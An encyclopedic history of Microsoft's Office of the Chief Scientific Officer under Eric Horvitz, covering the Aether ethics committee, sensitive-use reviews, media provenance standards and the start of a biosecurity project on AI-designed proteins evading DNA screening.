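# Microsoft's Office of the Chief Scientific Officer under Eric Horvitz

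## AI research and ethics review at Microsoft before 2020

Microsoft's chief scientific officer (CSO) advises the company's leaders on science, technology and their effects on society. Microsoft created the post in March 2020 and gave it to Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist who had directed the company's research labs until then. He still held it in November 2026. Microsoft lists AI, the biosciences and healthcare as his main subjects.

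By 2020 Horvitz had spent more than 25 years in Microsoft's research division. He had also helped build the company's internal system for reviewing risky uses of AI, and he later did much of his work as CSO through a committee formed in those years.

### Microsoft Research and Horvitz's career there

Richard Rashid, Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold founded Microsoft Research, the company's research division, in 1991. By early 2020, Horvitz was overseeing labs in Redmond, New York, Montreal, Bangalore, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Cambridge (England). In a podcast that Microsoft Research India (2020) released on 6 March, days before he took the new post, he recalled the mission statement that had won him over as a young researcher: expand the state of the art, move the results into products as fast as possible, and contribute to the vibrancy of the organisation.

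Horvitz argued that most competitors put their experts straight into product teams. Microsoft gave its researchers time, and in return they could advise the company on its direction as well as on improving existing products. That advisory role was fairly close to the job he was about to take. He also noticed that other groups at the company were by then doing work that only Microsoft Research had once done.

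Horvitz joined Microsoft when it bought a small firm that he and some colleagues had started to put their dissertation work onto personal computers. He was then at Stanford, where he earned both a medical degree and a PhD. He told Microsoft Research (2017) that he had meant to stay six months at most. Horvitz dates his arrival to 1992, while People Matters' *Microsoft appoints its first-ever chief scientific officer* gives 1993. He may have first visited in one year and started work in the next.

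He then worked for 16 years as a principal researcher, according to People Matters. The only dated list of his later posts is DeepAI's *Eric Horvitz*, a profile on an aggregator site and not a strong source. It lists him as deputy managing director of Microsoft Research from 2010, director from 2013, technical fellow from 2015 and director of Microsoft Research Labs after 2017. VideoLectures' *Eric Horvitz*, a speaker profile, partly matches this, listing him as distinguished scientist and director at Redmond.

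Technical fellow is a rank, not a specific job, that Microsoft gives to some of its most senior engineers and scientists. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Takes Spotlight Off Windows in AI-Focused Reorg*, a trade-press report from March 2018, also identifies Alex Kipman, the inventor of the Kinect and HoloLens, as a technical fellow. Microsoft was then putting him in charge of an engineering team.

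Horvitz's own research concerned decisions made under uncertainty, without enough time for a full analysis. His dissertation modeled a patient gasping for breath from one of two possible causes, each requiring a different treatment. The program's estimate of which cause is responsible changes as it computes, but the patient gets worse in the meantime. The program must therefore also estimate the value of further computation, and should act once the expected gain from a better answer falls below the expected harm of the delay.

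Horvitz's interest in what he called AI in the open world began with the technical point that any system is much simpler than the world it enters, so it will fail in ways that nobody saw in the laboratory, and it should estimate its own reliability. These limits also matter for ethics review, because they raise questions of fairness and explanation when a judge uses such a system in deciding a criminal case.

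He had also organised work on AI risks beyond those in Microsoft's products. He established the One Hundred Year Study on AI at Stanford and co-founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brought Microsoft and its main competitors together with academic and civil-society groups. In February 2017 he and colleagues asked about 50 computer scientists and others to describe their worst-case AI outcomes and every step leading to them. One team then defended each of six scenarios while another tried to refute it.

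### The Aether Committee

The fullest account of Microsoft's ethics committee is the page *Aether Committee* on Eric Horvitz's website. Horvitz co-founded and chairs the committee, so this is an insider's history, and it does not list cases or decisions.

Horvitz founded Aether, which stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research", in 2016 with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and senior lawyer. He said on the Pioneers of AI podcast (*Flourishing in the age of AI*) that he had approached Smith because AI systems were about to enter areas where only people had made decisions.

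Other sources date the committee later. Natasha Crampton, who now leads Microsoft's responsible AI work, told Microsoft's UK news site that the company established it in 2017. Redmond Channel Partner reported it as new in March 2018, when chief executive Satya Nadella announced it in a memo to staff. These dates are consistent if the founders agreed on the committee in 2016 and it began work in 2017, which Horvitz calls its first year. Accounts of its leadership are harder to reconcile, because the 2018 report had Smith and Harry Shum in charge and did not mention Horvitz. Shum was the head of AI and research and left Microsoft shortly before the CSO post existed. Perhaps he and Smith were responsible for the committee among the top executives while Horvitz ran it, but no source states this explicitly.

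Aether drew its members from research, engineering, law and policy. One of its first tasks was to help write Microsoft's six AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These principles were general enough that very few cases could be settled by them alone, and expert working groups under the main committee did most of the detailed work.

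Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, a company document from 2020, lists six of these groups:

- sensitive uses of AI
- bias and fairness
- intelligibility and explanation
- reliability and safety
- human-AI interaction
- engineering best practices

VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice*, which reports on a May 2020 case study from the University of California, Berkeley, counts seven. The extra one may have dealt with systems that learn to capture people's attention, which Horvitz mentioned alongside the others in March 2020.

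Researchers led at least some of the groups. Saleema Amershi of Microsoft Research, for example, co-chaired the one on human-AI interaction (Microsoft Research, *Research Collection*, 2020). The groups also built software, including Fairlearn, which lets developers measure whether a system treats groups of people differently, and InterpretML, which helps explain a model's output. In 2019 Aether started a project on media provenance, and it later organised cross-company "Laser studies" of new AI technologies.

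The sensitive uses group was the Aether group that could interfere with sales. In 2017 it proposed criteria for identifying AI applications that needed special study before deployment, and Aether set up a procedure around them called the Sensitive Uses review. A panel with mixed expertise examined the facts of a case, compared it with earlier decisions, and wrote guidance for the product team. The panel took new or difficult cases to the main Aether Committee, which discussed and refined the advice. If a question remained unresolved, Aether left the decision to the Senior Leadership Team, Microsoft's top executives, and gave them a summary of the case and often several options, with the benefits and drawbacks of each.

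### The three criteria

A proposed product or service counts as sensitive if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any one of the following:

- causing significant physical or psychological injury to an individual
- having a consequential negative effect on someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as immigration status, credit, education, employment, healthcare or housing
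- restricting or undermining someone's human rights, including privacy, freedom from discrimination, freedom of expression and peaceful assembly

Horvitz pictures these as rings around a person, with bodily and mental harm closest in and threats to rights furthest out.

People had to review any project that met a criterion, but Microsoft would not necessarily refuse it. Because the criteria included "misuse", the review had to consider a customer's possible behaviour as well as the quality of the software. The criteria were broad, and software that ranks job applicants or scores loans would plainly meet them, even if it worked well.

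Horvitz calls the definition "remarkably stable" over the years. That seems broadly right, though Microsoft's wording has varied. *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated Microsoft training page, uses "denial of consequential services" instead of the longer clause about legal position and life opportunities. The shorter phrase appears to cover less.

### A face recognition case

The same training page describes a case in which a law enforcement agency asked Microsoft for a face recognition system to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside.

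Microsoft does not go through the criteria one by one, so this matching of risks to criteria is illustrative. A false match at a traffic stop could lead an officer to use force against, and possibly injure, a driver he wrongly believes is a wanted suspect. It could also lead to a wrongful arrest, which affects the driver's legal position. Scanning drivers' faces intrudes on their privacy, and because such systems made more mistakes with women and minorities, it also threatens freedom from discrimination. Any one of these risks would have been enough to trigger a review. But a false match inside a prison could also harm someone, so the review had to distinguish the traffic stops from the prison uses, which the criteria alone do not do.

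An employee reported all three uses through a central submission tool. A "Responsible AI Champ", an employee assigned to spot such issues in engineering and sales teams, gathered the facts and checked for precedents, and the case then went to Aether's sensitive uses working group. The group judged the traffic stops premature because neither the technology nor the conditions around it were mature enough to contain the harm from the system's mistakes. Microsoft explained this to the customer, who dropped the idea. The group supported a trial version for the prison uses, on condition that people kept control of the system and that the customer trained its staff, exchanged feedback with Microsoft, and came back to Microsoft before going any further.

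Smith gave a similar account at Stanford in April 2019. According to *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*, a Reuters report published by VOA, Microsoft turned down a California agency that wanted to run a face scan whenever its officers pulled anyone over. Smith added that the company had refused to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated as not free, but had agreed to supply the technology to an American prison.

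No source connects the California deal to the training case, and some details do not fit together well. Microsoft (2021), in a post by Crampton, dates the refusal to a local California police department to "as early as 2018", whereas the training case involves an office that Microsoft set up only in 2019. VentureBeat describes the prison as federal, and a local police department would not run a federal prison. Microsoft may have retold an older case as if its later procedure had applied, or combined more than one case into a teaching example.

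The other outside reports also rest on what Microsoft's executives said. In April 2018, GeekWire's *Microsoft is turning down some sales over AI ethics* quoted Horvitz telling a conference at Carnegie Mellon University that the committee "has teeth" and that the company had cut off significant sales. CIO Dive covered the same talk and later clarified its article, which now refers to sales to potential customers. A Microsoft spokesman declined to name the customers in Smith's examples, and the Berkeley study drew in part on an interview with Horvitz. It is hard to doubt that Microsoft refused some deals, since two senior executives said so on the record and one gave details. But nobody outside the company can tell from these accounts how many deals it refused, what they were worth, or whether it would have refused them without Aether.

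Microsoft refused to sell face recognition to one police force, but it did not adopt a general policy against police sales until June 2020. In December 2018 it had promised to be open about the technology's shortcomings without ruling out sales to police. *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition technology* (Vanian, 2020) reported that Smith, after those two competitors had acted, said Microsoft would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it.

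### The Office of Responsible AI

By 2019 Aether was advising on principles, building tools and running a review that could delay a sale. That year Microsoft moved the ongoing duties to a new team, the Office of Responsible AI (ORA), which Aether had helped form. Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, came to lead it. ORA took over the Sensitive Uses review and the company-wide rules on AI, along with training and public policy work.

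Microsoft published the rules internally in the fall of 2019 as a Responsible AI Standard. Ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams tried it out. According to Crampton, they sometimes struggled because it was so open-ended and asked for more concrete requirements, so a second version followed. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, whose title refers to a Microsoft chatbot that failed publicly in 2016, described most of the company's AI policies as still in a pilot phase.

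ORA handled more than two hundred Sensitive Uses reviews between July 2019 and January 2021. The number rose from March 2020 as teams and customers turned to AI during the Covid-19 pandemic. Crampton did not say how many uses were refused, but some reviews led to limits instead. For Custom Neural Voice, a service that creates synthetic voices and could help someone impersonate a real speaker, Microsoft restricted which customers could have access, defined acceptable uses, and added technical checks that the speaker was taking part (Microsoft, 2022).

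Aether continued to advise senior leaders, ORA and engineering teams on new questions, though its role still partly overlapped with ORA's. Under the procedure on the training page, ORA and the Champs handle cases when an earlier one provides guidance. Cases without precedent still go to Aether's working group and, if necessary, to the main committee. The Senior Leadership Team decides novel cases with high stakes. Aether could therefore still influence a decision a great deal, particularly the first of its kind, without having the final say.

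People outside Microsoft easily overlook that Aether's role is advisory. Rana el Kaliouby, the host of Pioneers of AI, said to Horvitz that he headed a safety board that approves the company's AI products. He responded by describing Aether, without addressing the word "approve". He had been more precise in the March 2020 podcast, where he called Aether an "ethics advisory board" that deliberates on hard questions and guides senior leadership.

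## March 2020: the new post, its remit and its place in the company

The new post came at the end of a reorganisation that had started four months earlier with Harry Shum. As head of AI and research, Shum led all of Microsoft Research, including the labs that Horvitz directed.

### Shum's exit and Scott's takeover

Microsoft announced on 13 November 2019 that Shum would leave early the next year, Northwest Asian Weekly (2019) reported. He led the AI and Research group, which Nadella had created in 2016 as a fourth engineering division alongside Office, Windows and Cloud & Enterprise. The group grew from 5,000 to 8,000 people in its first year, according to GeekWire. Shum also set the company's overall AI strategy and oversaw product groups such as Bing, according to his Microsoft staff page, *Harry Shum*.

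Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer (CTO), took over all of these duties and kept his existing job. He had been an executive at LinkedIn when Microsoft bought it. Bloomberg News' *Microsoft's head of AI and research to leave the company* reported that the handover was "effective immediately", so Scott had been responsible for Microsoft Research for about four months when Horvitz changed jobs.

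Press reports gave Shum's last day as 1 February 2020, while Microsoft's staff page lists him as executive vice president until 1 March. He may have stopped work in February and kept the title for another month. Either way, he had left by the time Microsoft named Horvitz chief scientific officer.

### The announcement

The appointment became public on Tuesday 10 March 2020. Business Insider's *Microsoft adds a chief scientific officer to its upper leadership* (2020) is time-stamped 5:47 a.m. Indian time on 11 March, which was 5:17 p.m. on 10 March at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, and Microsoft had confirmed the news by then. Some accounts give the later date, probably because of the time difference and articles written the next day. For example, Bekker (2020), in *Former Microsoft Research Director Becomes Its First Chief Scientific Officer*, wrote on the afternoon of 11 March and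 dated Horvitz's own announcement only to "this week". The day Horvitz started the job is unknown.

Microsoft seems not to have issued a press release. Horvitz announced the job on LinkedIn, and the company emailed statements to CNBC and Business Insider. Business Insider reported that the changes came "at the behest of" Scott, but did not say where it got this information. If that is right, Scott pushed for the reorganisation, though the idea of a chief scientific officer could have come from Nadella or Horvitz.

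### The remit

Horvitz described his new job in a LinkedIn post, which GeekWire quoted at length. He wrote that he was to give "cross-company leadership" on scientific developments and on issues where science, technology and society meet. He looked forward to having a deeper influence on the company's activities and investments, and on its understanding of how current plans related to future trends and "potential surprises".

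The other statement came from a Microsoft spokesperson, in an email to CNBC that Becker's Hospital Review reproduced in *Microsoft taps first chief scientist*. It opens with nearly the same sentence as the LinkedIn post, then gives more detail. Horvitz "and his org" would be responsible for advising on Microsoft's scientific directions and capabilities. This work included "standing up new initiatives", guiding the company on its priorities, and judging which areas of science and technology it should invest in.

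The spokesperson listed initiatives under "advising", so it is unclear whether the office would launch them itself or only recommend them. The office was more likely meant to launch them, since Microsoft's later job notices describe its staff starting projects. Its remit on money looks narrower, because it was to assess areas for investment and neither Horvitz nor the spokesperson mentioned a fund that he could invest.

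The main change from Horvitz's old job was the "cross-company" remit. He had managed researchers in one division as director of the labs, but as CSO he was to advise the whole company, including product groups that he did not run and that had no obvious duty to follow his advice.

Horvitz said his office would work on the principles, applications and directions of AI, as well as biology, medical informatics, physics, sustainability, economics, and the social and behavioural sciences. Bekker connected the appointment to Microsoft's recent moves beyond software, into quantum computing, healthcare and a plan to become carbon negative (to remove more carbon from the air than it emits). That would explain the inclusion of physics and sustainability, the fields furthest from Horvitz's own research. The press quoted no projects, deadlines or order of priority from him. Microsoft does not list physics,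 sustainability or economics among his main subjects today.

AI was probably the post's top priority even in 2020. In an email to Business Insider, Microsoft singled it out as one of the "critical areas" on which Horvitz would advise, and the outlet's reporter thought he would provide some of the companywide guidance on AI that would otherwise have come from Shum. On this view, Microsoft divided Shum's old role, giving Scott the authority over people and products and Horvitz part of the job of thinking ahead.

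### Peter Lee takes over the labs

Horvitz stopped running the labs when he became CSO. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Healthcare, took over Microsoft Research and kept his healthcare job. Lee had joined Microsoft Research as a manager in 2010. Before that, according to Pulse 2.0's *Microsoft Readjusts Research Group*, he had headed the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon University and an office at DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency.

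Lee's new job looks larger than the one Horvitz left. Horvitz had been overseeing six labs, which did not include the Beijing lab that Shum had helped to found, whereas Lee was to oversee every lab. Lee also got the teams that try to turn research into new businesses, which GeekWire names as Research Canvas, Healthcare NExT and Foundry99, and he was expected to bring the company's healthcare projects closer to its research. GeekWire called Horvitz's move a promotion. It may well have been one in rank, but he went from managing six labs to an office whose size Microsoft did not give.

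Some technology sites wrongly reported that Horvitz would run the research division. WinBuzz's *Microsoft Names First Ever Chief Scientific Office to Lead Microsoft Research* puts him "at the helm" of a newly unified division. OnMSFT wrote that Scott had become head of AI and research and that Horvitz would "assume that role", but in the next sentence put Lee in charge of Microsoft Research.

Both sites were retelling CNBC's story, and the confusion probably began there. CNBC seems to have reported together that Microsoft had its first chief scientist and that a single executive would now run all of its research. Pulse 2.0, another retelling, refers near the top to "one executive overseeing the whole operation" but identifies Lee as the head of Microsoft Research only several paragraphs later, after a long passage on Horvitz. A hurried reader could easily confuse the two men. Other articles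 based on CNBC's story avoided the mistake, including Thurrott's *Microsoft Appoints First Chief Scientific Officer, Unifies Research Groups* and MSPoweruser's *Peter Lee becomes the head of Microsoft Research*. Business Insider, which had its own email from Microsoft, also reported that Lee would run the labs, so there is little doubt that he did.

### Influence over products

The spokesperson wrote of advice, guidance and assessment, which all leave the decision to someone else. Neither the spokesperson nor Horvitz mentioned any power to stop a product. Microsoft already had the Sensitive Uses review for risky AI projects. Horvitz still led the Aether committee, so he could influence the hardest cases through it regardless of his new title.

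The office's later job notices mention "reviews" among its work. Microsoft's *Research Intern*, a notice for internships in 2024, lists the word alongside "syntheses" and "deep dives on promising research areas", so it more likely means surveys of a scientific field than approval of products. Microsoft could have given Horvitz a veto privately, but no account of the appointment describes one.

### Senior leadership and reporting line

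Two press accounts made the post sound very senior. Bekker (2020), in *Horvitz Assumes New Role as Chief Scientific Officer at Microsoft*, wrote that Microsoft had "added a new office to the C-suite", and Business Insider's headline placed Horvitz in the company's "upper leadership". Neither phrase establishes that he joined the Senior Leadership Team. Membership matters for the CSO's influence because Aether sent its unresolved cases to this team, and someone outside it could only recommend how to decide them.

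An undated profile on the news site MacSurfer lists all 14 members of the team, and Horvitz is not one of them. Its writer knew that Shum had left and expected a new head of LinkedIn in June, so the profile dates from the first half of 2020. It may predate Horvitz's appointment by a few weeks, in which case his absence would not show that the new post was outside the team.

When Microsoft (2017) announced that it had created the post of CTO for Scott, it said that he was joining the Senior Leadership Team and would report directly to Nadella. Companies tend to mention such details. No outlet that quoted Horvitz or the spokesperson in March 2020 reported anything similar, so Horvitz probably did not join the team, though an omission from an email is weak evidence.

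The March 2020 reports do not name Horvitz's boss either. Scott is the obvious candidate, since he had run Shum's group since November and reportedly asked for the changes. But the new post covered the whole company, so Microsoft could have moved Horvitz out of that group to report directly to Nadella, or to Smith, with whom he had founded Aether.

The best evidence that Horvitz's office was part of Scott's Office of the CTO is *Dean Carignan*, a Microsoft staff page. Carignan describes himself there as chief of staff of the "Office of the Chief Scientist" and mentions working with "other parts of the Office of the CTO", which implies that his own office was also part of it. He is also chief of staff of Aether, so the chief scientist he works for is almost certainly Horvitz. However, the page has no date, and Microsoft may have placed the office under Scott some time after 2020. Horvitz probably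 reported to Scott from the start, but no source confirms it.

### The office's name and staff

Microsoft had not settled on a name for the office when it announced the post, or at least did not use one in public. The spokesperson called it "his org". The earliest dated use of "Office of the Chief Scientific Officer" that can be found is in the notice for 2024 internships. By September 2025, the company had shortened the name to OCSO in its *Senior Applied Scientist* notice, but its *Research Intern* notice for 2026 uses the full name. These notices survive as copies on outside job boards, but the *Research Intern* page on Microsoft's own website also uses the full name. Carignan's "Office of the Chief Scientist" may be an older version or a looser one.

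Horvitz was meant to have staff from the beginning, since the spokesperson referred to an organisation as well as to him. Microsoft has not published the size of the staff or its budget. Besides Carignan, the staff include Jessica Young, the office's director of science and technology policy, who previously advised the White House on AI policy. Microsoft's *Jessica Young* does not give the year she joined.

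The 2025 notice gives some idea of how the office works, although the office may have changed a good deal since 2020. Microsoft wanted a scientist to plan new projects directly with Horvitz, act as his liaison with other teams, and organise projects that drew in researchers and engineers from across the company. The notice lists Microsoft Research, alongside product divisions, as a separate group to collaborate with, which fits the 2020 split between Horvitz and Lee. The description suggests a small team that borrows most of its labour from elsewhere, but the notice gives no headcount.

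## 2020 to 2024: media authenticity, early reviews of GPT-4 and public policy

The first big project Horvitz promoted as chief scientific officer dealt with media provenance, meaning technical methods for certifying where an image, video or recording came from and whether anyone has altered it. The project had begun more than a year before he got the title.

### From a whiteboard to Project Origin

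At the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2019, Horvitz watched several deepfakes (convincing AI-made videos of real people) with the director of a major news organisation, who asked him what could be done. According to his account, published by Microsoft (2021), he then sketched a system combining watermarks, strong security and a record of permitted changes, and took it to four colleagues at Microsoft Research. The four included Henrique Malvar, an expert in signal processing, and Paul England, who had developed security chips for computers.

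Horvitz asked the group for a "glass-to-glass" system, which would follow a recording from the light striking the camera to the pixels on a viewer's screen. It had to accept a file after normal editing and transmission, but reject one that had been altered further. The group spent hours at a whiteboard proposing designs and attacking them, and called the result AMP.

In 2021 Horvitz said AMP stood for "Authentication of Media via Provenance" and described it as an effort by researchers and engineers. His website gives the name as "Aether Media Provenance" and lists it as a project of Aether, the ethics committee. Both descriptions can be true, since he chaired Aether and also ran the labs where the team's first members worked. AMP began before the CSO's office existed.

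The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the New York Times and Microsoft then formed Project Origin to try the idea on news. Horvitz's team already knew people at CBC/Radio-Canada and the New York Times through a Partnership on AI working group. According to his website, Origin began with a visit to the BBC's headquarters in 2019, but in his 2021 account the partners set it up in 2020, so they probably agreed on it in 2019 and launched it in 2020. By July 2020 he was speaking for the project under his new title, in a statement published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2020).

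In Origin's prototype, a publisher signed a digital fingerprint of a video and stored it in a ledger. The viewer's browser or video player looked up the entry and showed whether the publisher had certified the video.

### The September 2020 announcement and C2PA

Two months before the 2020 US presidential election, Horvitz and Tom Burt, the Microsoft vice president in charge of customer security, announced two technologies in *New steps to combat disinformation* (Burt and Horvitz, 2020).

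Video Authenticator estimated the chance that AI had manipulated a photo or video, and could score a video frame by frame. It looked for the boundary where a fake blends into the original picture, and for slight fading that people might miss. Burt and Horvitz offered it only as a short-term aid, because they thought deepfakes would inevitably beat conventional detectors. At first, news outlets and political campaigns could get it only through an outside partner, which was to explain its limits to them.

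The other technology, the longer-term answer, consisted of a tool in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, that attached signed provenance data to a file, and a reader that checked the data.

Burt and Horvitz wrote that Microsoft Research developed the detector with Aether and the company's responsible AI team, and that Microsoft Research and Azure developed the signing tool with a company program on election security. They did not mention Horvitz's office in either case. His role as CSO seems to have been to bring teams and outside partners together and to speak for the work, which is close to the "cross-company leadership" he had described in March.

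In February 2021 Microsoft and the BBC joined Adobe, Arm, Intel and Truepic, a photo verification company, in founding the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe was leading a separate effort to let artists and photographers claim their work, and a common standard would let one company's software read another's data. Truepic reported that Horvitz opened the event where the coalition presented version 1.0 of the standard.

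### How a viewer checks a file

The C2PA standard is called Content Credentials. Suppose a newspaper publishes a photo. Its software writes a manifest, a record of where the picture came from and how the paper edited it. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and puts it in the manifest. It then signs the manifest with a cryptographic key that only the newspaper holds.

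A reader's software then looks for a signed manifest, checks that the signature is valid and the signer is on a list of trusted parties, and recomputes the hash. If someone has altered the image, the new hash doesn't match the original and the check fails.

A successful check identifies the signer and shows that nobody has changed the picture or the manifest since the signing. The newspaper could still have signed a staged photo of the flood, so the reader has to decide whether to trust the newspaper.

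The check is also useless if the manifest is gone. A screenshot removes it, and some social media sites drop it when a user uploads a file. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem for Microsoft. Horvitz was one of its twelve authors, as were Malvar and England from the original whiteboard group. A photo without a manifest may be a fake, a genuine picture from an ordinary camera, or a certified picture that lost its data. Young and colleagues expected most files to lack provenance data until more companies adopt the standard.

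They recommended adding an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy of the manifest. This works well if a website has removed only the manifest. A screenshot or recompressed copy would still fail the strict test even if the watermark survived, because its hash would no longer match.

To see how often a combination of methods gives a reliable answer, they listed 60 possible sets of results from checking a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint (here, a looser kind of hash that also matches similar pictures). Only 20 gave high confidence, and in each of these either the attached manifest was valid or the watermark led to a stored manifest with a matching hash. Fingerprints could not provide that confidence because two different pictures can share one, but they can help a human investigator. They assumed that the file came from a secure online service, which is a favourable case.

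Young and colleagues also described attacks that use accurate provenance data to mislead. Someone could take a genuine photo of a protest, use an AI tool to erase a speck of litter, and let the tool sign the result. The manifest would correctly record an AI edit, but a website that shortened that record to an "AI-generated" label would discredit a real event. The researchers propose showing viewers which part of the picture changed, and the original if possible.

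Preventing someone from forging a camera's manifest is harder. The owner of a PC can usually alter any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest, and many cameras lack secure chips. Young and colleagues concluded that a conventional offline device cannot provide high confidence in its manifests without secure hardware.

Apple announced one such design in September 2026. In its Reference Image mode, the iPhone's camera sensor signs the raw picture before the data leaves it. Sam Gregory, who has long worked on such tools for human rights groups and helped with C2PA's guiding principles, considers it the most reliable approach to capture so far (Gregory 2026, *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*). He also points out that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks detect photos of screens, which matters because a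 sensor could correctly sign a photo of a fake image.

### Adoption by 2026

Content Credentials has spread widely, at least by the number of organisations. C2PA (2026) reported in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of it. Google, OpenAI and TikTok use the standard, and Nikon, Leica and Canon have built it into some cameras. C2PA added TikTok to its steering committee in July. In October the British government announced a trial of the standard on some of its own material, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*.

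The 6,000 figure comes from the coalition itself, and it does not measure how many files reach viewers with their credentials intact. A Washington Post test, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, suggests that many do not. The newspaper uploaded an AI-made video to eight large social platforms, and all eight removed its credentials. Only YouTube added a warning, in the video's description.

Labelling is a little better than that test implies. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI-made posts, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, which appears to cover the same March 2026 study, adds that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Platforms can label a post without keeping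 its manifest, so these figures are weak evidence of whether a viewer could check the file.

Young and colleagues described a California law that requires large platforms, from January 2027, to detect provenance data that follows a recognised standard, show it to users and, where technically feasible, keep it. The law also calls for AI companies to provide disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which the Microsoft authors consider beyond current technology. They expected sophisticated attackers, such as governments, to be able to defeat every method they examined.

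Microsoft has been less definite about its own products. Its blog post accompanying the study, *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, called the work "already underway across our products". But MIT Technology Review reported that the company had not committed to following the study's recommendations, according to HIFA's *MIT* (2026), a forum post that quotes the article.

### Laser studies

The media report came out of a Laser study, the format Microsoft also used to examine GitHub Copilot and GPT-4 before their release. In each study, experts from across the company spend weeks or months analysing what one new, potentially disruptive AI technology can do and what could go wrong. They report the results to Microsoft's senior leaders and recommend immediate safeguards and longer-term research.

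Most of this happens inside the company, so the media report is a rare public example of what a study produces. The team worked on it for several months in 2025 and included specialists in AI, security, social science, law-related policy and product operations. They estimated how far each method would reduce 14 kinds of harm, including blackmail, harassment and phishing, but published only a general summary without figures. The expected benefit varied by method, and combining methods could increase it, but for some harms it was low whichever method was used. The recommendations are mostly things that companies and regulators "should consider", and an engineering team is free not to follow them.

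Horvitz's website credits Aether with organising and leading Laser studies. Young and colleagues instead put the Office of the Chief Scientific Officer in charge, and expand "Laser" as "Longer-term AI Safety in Engineering and Research". Perhaps the studies moved from the committee to the office. Any such move may have made little practical difference, because Horvitz leads both and Dean Carignan is their chief of staff. Aether is the safer attribution for the Copilot and GPT-4 studies.

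### Copilot and GPT-4 before release

GitHub Copilot suggests code to programmers as they type, and GPT-4 is a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. According to Horvitz's website, the Laser studies of both gave the product teams guidance months before general release. The dates support this for GPT-4, since Horvitz (2024) recalls in his essay *A Moment in Time for AI* that internal studies of an early version took place in August 2022, seven months before the launch. He does not call them Laser studies, but they were probably the same work or closely connected to it.

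It is much harder to tell what the advice changed. On his website, Horvitz calls the studies "influential" and mentions recommended safeguards and follow-up work, but he does not name a feature that a team altered, a risk it reduced or a release it postponed. Microsoft's executives, by contrast, cited a refused sale when they described the Sensitive Uses review. Horvitz's account of the Laser studies is good evidence that his experts saw the models early and gave advice, but weak evidence that the advice had an effect.

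His reasons for wanting to study GPT-4 so early are clearer. In the AI systems he had built earlier in his career, probability theory gave each step a clear meaning. In 2024 he wrote that much of how generative models work in detail was still a mystery, and he compared research on them to the study of nervous systems. If nobody can predict from theory what a model will do, people have to test it, and a company that waits until release will learn about some of the problems from its customers.

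What he saw in August 2022 also persuaded him to seek opinions outside the company. He got permission to show the confidential model to experts in a range of disciplines, and edited their essays on how people might benefit from it. The collection, the *AI Anthology*, was published in 2023. He describes this as his own initiative and does not mention Aether or his office. Horvitz's home page also lists early research on GPT-4's general abilities and its answers to medical problems. These studies describe the model as researchers found it in 2022 and 2023, and later models have long surpassed it.

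### Government service and policy

Horvitz's government roles were mostly personal appointments. Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body that advised on AI and defence, where he chaired the work on ethical and trustworthy AI. He also served on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts, and was still a member when he wrote his June 2024 essay. On his home page, he highlights the council's study of cyber-physical resilience, which concerns keeping services such as power and water running when the computers they depend on fail or are attacked.

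These seats gave him access to officials that internal advisers normally lack, but they did not come with the CSO's job. Congress had been consulting him for years. In November 2016, while still at Microsoft Research, he testified at a Senate hearing that he describes as Congress's first on AI.

On 3 May 2022, Horvitz testified before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, at a hearing on how the Defense Department could use AI in its cyber operations. This testimony was more closely connected to his post as CSO, and Microsoft features it on his staff page under that title. He spoke both as a scientist and as an executive of a company that sells software to the department.

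In January 2024, Microsoft pledged support for the National AI Research Resource pilot, a US government program that gives researchers access to computing power, data and other resources for AI work. Horvitz signed the announcement on Microsoft's blog as chief scientific officer, so by then he was publicly making commitments on the company's behalf as well as advising it.

In his 2024 essay, Horvitz called for investment in technology and policy to "understand, shape, and regulate" the effects of AI, and argued that society did not have to accept whatever an unregulated market produced. His list of risks began with media integrity and biosecurity. He also thought AI scientists should warn officials and the public early about important developments, much as he had tried to do with GPT-4. The essay does not propose a particular law or a limit on how fast companies develop AI.

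## 2025 and 2026: biosecurity, understanding AI and a reorganised Microsoft

When Horvitz put biosecurity near the top of his list of AI risks in June 2024, he was about eight months into a confidential project on it. He and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineering specialist on his staff, had found that AI tools could rewrite known toxins so that DNA manufacturers' safety checks no longer detected them. Microsoft calls the effort to repair those checks the Paraphrase Project, and it is the best-documented work by the office's own staff.

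### How companies screen DNA orders

A biologist who wants to study a protein usually needs DNA that encodes it, and can order the DNA from a company that makes it to specification. The company checks who the customer is and screens the order with software. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the software compares the order with lists of worrying sequences, mostly from toxins and pathogens.

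This works well as long as dangerous proteins resemble the ones on the list. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. But two quite different chains can fold into similar shapes. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, said on a Microsoft Research podcast that most screening relies on similarity to natural sequences, and that AI design tools weaken the connection between similarity and risk.

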